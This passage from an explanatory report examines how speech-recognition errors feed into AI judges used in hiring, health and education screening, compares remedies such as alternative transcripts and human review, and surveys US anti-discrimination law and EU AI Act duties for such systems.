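Testing a new recogniser, judge or prompt takes little work after the first time, because the operator can reuse the recordings, reference transcripts and human scores. The comparison is also precise, since the same people appear before and after the change. If an update alters 30 of group B's 430 verdicts and 22 of those changes are from pass to fail, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Vendors can update a hosted model without telling customers, so it also makes sense to rerun the test on a schedule. The operator should withhold some of the recordings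 from the developers, who may otherwise tune the prompt until it works only on those recordings.

A different microphone or population requires new recordings. So does a new set of interview questions, because it changes which words matter. The Uniform Guidelines set no fixed interval for retesting, and under the Code of Federal Regulations an employer may use a validated procedure until it should be "reviewed for currency".

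### Choosing a remedy

Once the recordings have human scores, an operator can rerun the chain with each possible remedy and see which one reduces the errors, and for which speakers.

Training the judge on ASR transcripts suits a chain that has thousands of human-scored recordings and a recogniser that rarely changes, since a new recogniser may make different errors. If the judge is a general language model, its prompt can instead include a few scored ASR transcripts as examples. This might work better than the general warning, which barely helped in the Korean experiment, but it should be tested separately.

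Many recognisers can also output several possible transcripts with estimated probabilities. Suppose a recogniser gives "I have now taken the tablets" a probability of 0.55 and "I have not taken the tablets" 0.45. The judge scores the first at 95 and the second at 5. The weighted average is 54.5, just above the cutoff of 50, so no nurse phones the patient. Averaging is the wrong response here because the two scores show that it is unclear whether the patient took the tablets. When the scores differ widely, a person should check the recording.

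Alternative transcripts help only if one of them contains the right words. They may all correct a learner's grammar mistakes or contain the same errors caused by an accent. Adding a transcript from an unrelated recogniser would probably reveal more errors. Confidence values are also risky because a judge may treat low confidence as a sign that the candidate spoke unclearly. If group B's scores fall when the judge receives confidence values, the operator should use those values only to choose recordings for review.

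Human review is the only one of these remedies that can recover words missing from every transcript, but reviewers have to listen to the audio, not just read the transcript. The cost of review depends on how well the operator selects the doubtful cases. Suppose the operator flags 86 of group B's 430 recordings, and these include 30 of the 43 flips. A random 86 would include about nine. The flagged recordings still leave out 13 flips, so reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged recordings to estimate how many flips were missed.

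For hiring and health screening, the most promising approach is probably to use alternative transcripts to find doubtful cases and have people decide them. Retraining is better suited to improving average results than to protecting an individual with an unusual voice.

### US hiring law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

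Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978 to explain how employers should check their tests. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example above, suppose 258 people in group A and 224 in group B pass on reference transcripts, a ratio of 0.87. On ASR transcripts, 255 and 199 pass, so transcription alone lowers the ratio to 0.78, below the 80% threshold.

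If a test has an adverse impact, the employer is supposed to validate it, for example by showing that scores predict job performance. Otherwise, the Guidelines don't require a validity study, and they have no separate requirement for speech recognisers. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing rules may apply to AI selection tools, but it was advice without legal force.

Campion reviewed nearly 20 studies and concluded that machine learning can meet the Guidelines' principles and generally doesn't widen differences in pass rates by race or gender. This is encouraging for models trained on human scores. But Campion also describes machine learning as "incapable of subjectivity and bias", which is hard to reconcile with the finding that audio judges gave different content scores to identical scripts read in different accents.

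The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that they are unconstitutional because they push employers towards race-based decisions. It also objected that validation is burdensome, counting 34 essential documentation requirements for a study that links scores to job performance. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. It has also stopped investigating disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death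 of Disparate Impact*.

Title VII hasn't changed. Applicants and state agencies can still bring claims. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law. Courts may also keep using the Guidelines' principles after the EEOC withdraws them. Some states and cities, by contrast, require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

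If courts adopt the Justice Department's reading, employers will need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while applicants will have to prove exactly what caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. The crossed test could provide evidence for both. The transcription effect isolates the recogniser's contribution, and rerunning the chain with another recogniser shows whether a better option exists. But the employer or vendor holds the recordings, so an applicant would usually have to sue to get them.

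Booth and colleagues also explain that US employers can't use membership of a protected group to adjust decisions, even to compensate for software that works less well for that group. Employers can measure errors by race, but they shouldn't correct for them by adding points to one group's scores. Reviewing only one ethnic group's rejected candidates would also be legally risky, even if that group's transcripts had the most mistakes. Low recogniser confidence is a safer reason for review because the same criterion applies to everyone.

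In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing them by race. The Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone. An employer should therefore test and fix the chain before using it on real candidates.

Disability needs separate attention because the Uniform Guidelines don't cover it. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skills being measured rather than a candidate's impaired speech, unless speech is what the test measures. A chain that loses half of a deaf candidate's words is unlikely to meet that requirement.

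### US education and the EU AI Act

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including most schools and universities. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025, saying the law covers only intentional discrimination. A speaking test that unintentionally scores one ethnic group too low is therefore harder to challenge under federal law than a job interview with the same fault. Disability law still applies to schools.

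The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software as high-risk if it evaluates job candidates, decides admission to education or assesses what students have learned. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply to hiring and education from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products covered by existing safety laws from August 2, 2028. Those products can include medical devices, and so some health-screening tools.

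Providers will have to test these systems on data that represent the intended users, check the data for bias, and report accuracy, including for particular groups where appropriate. They must also design the systems for human oversight and monitor them in use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and some changes of recogniser or judge could count as substantial.

The Act sets no maximum WER or flip rate. Its accuracy requirement applies to the high-risk system, which in a chained evaluator is the whole chain. A provider that could show only a WER and the judge's performance on clean text would therefore have a weak case that it had met the requirement.
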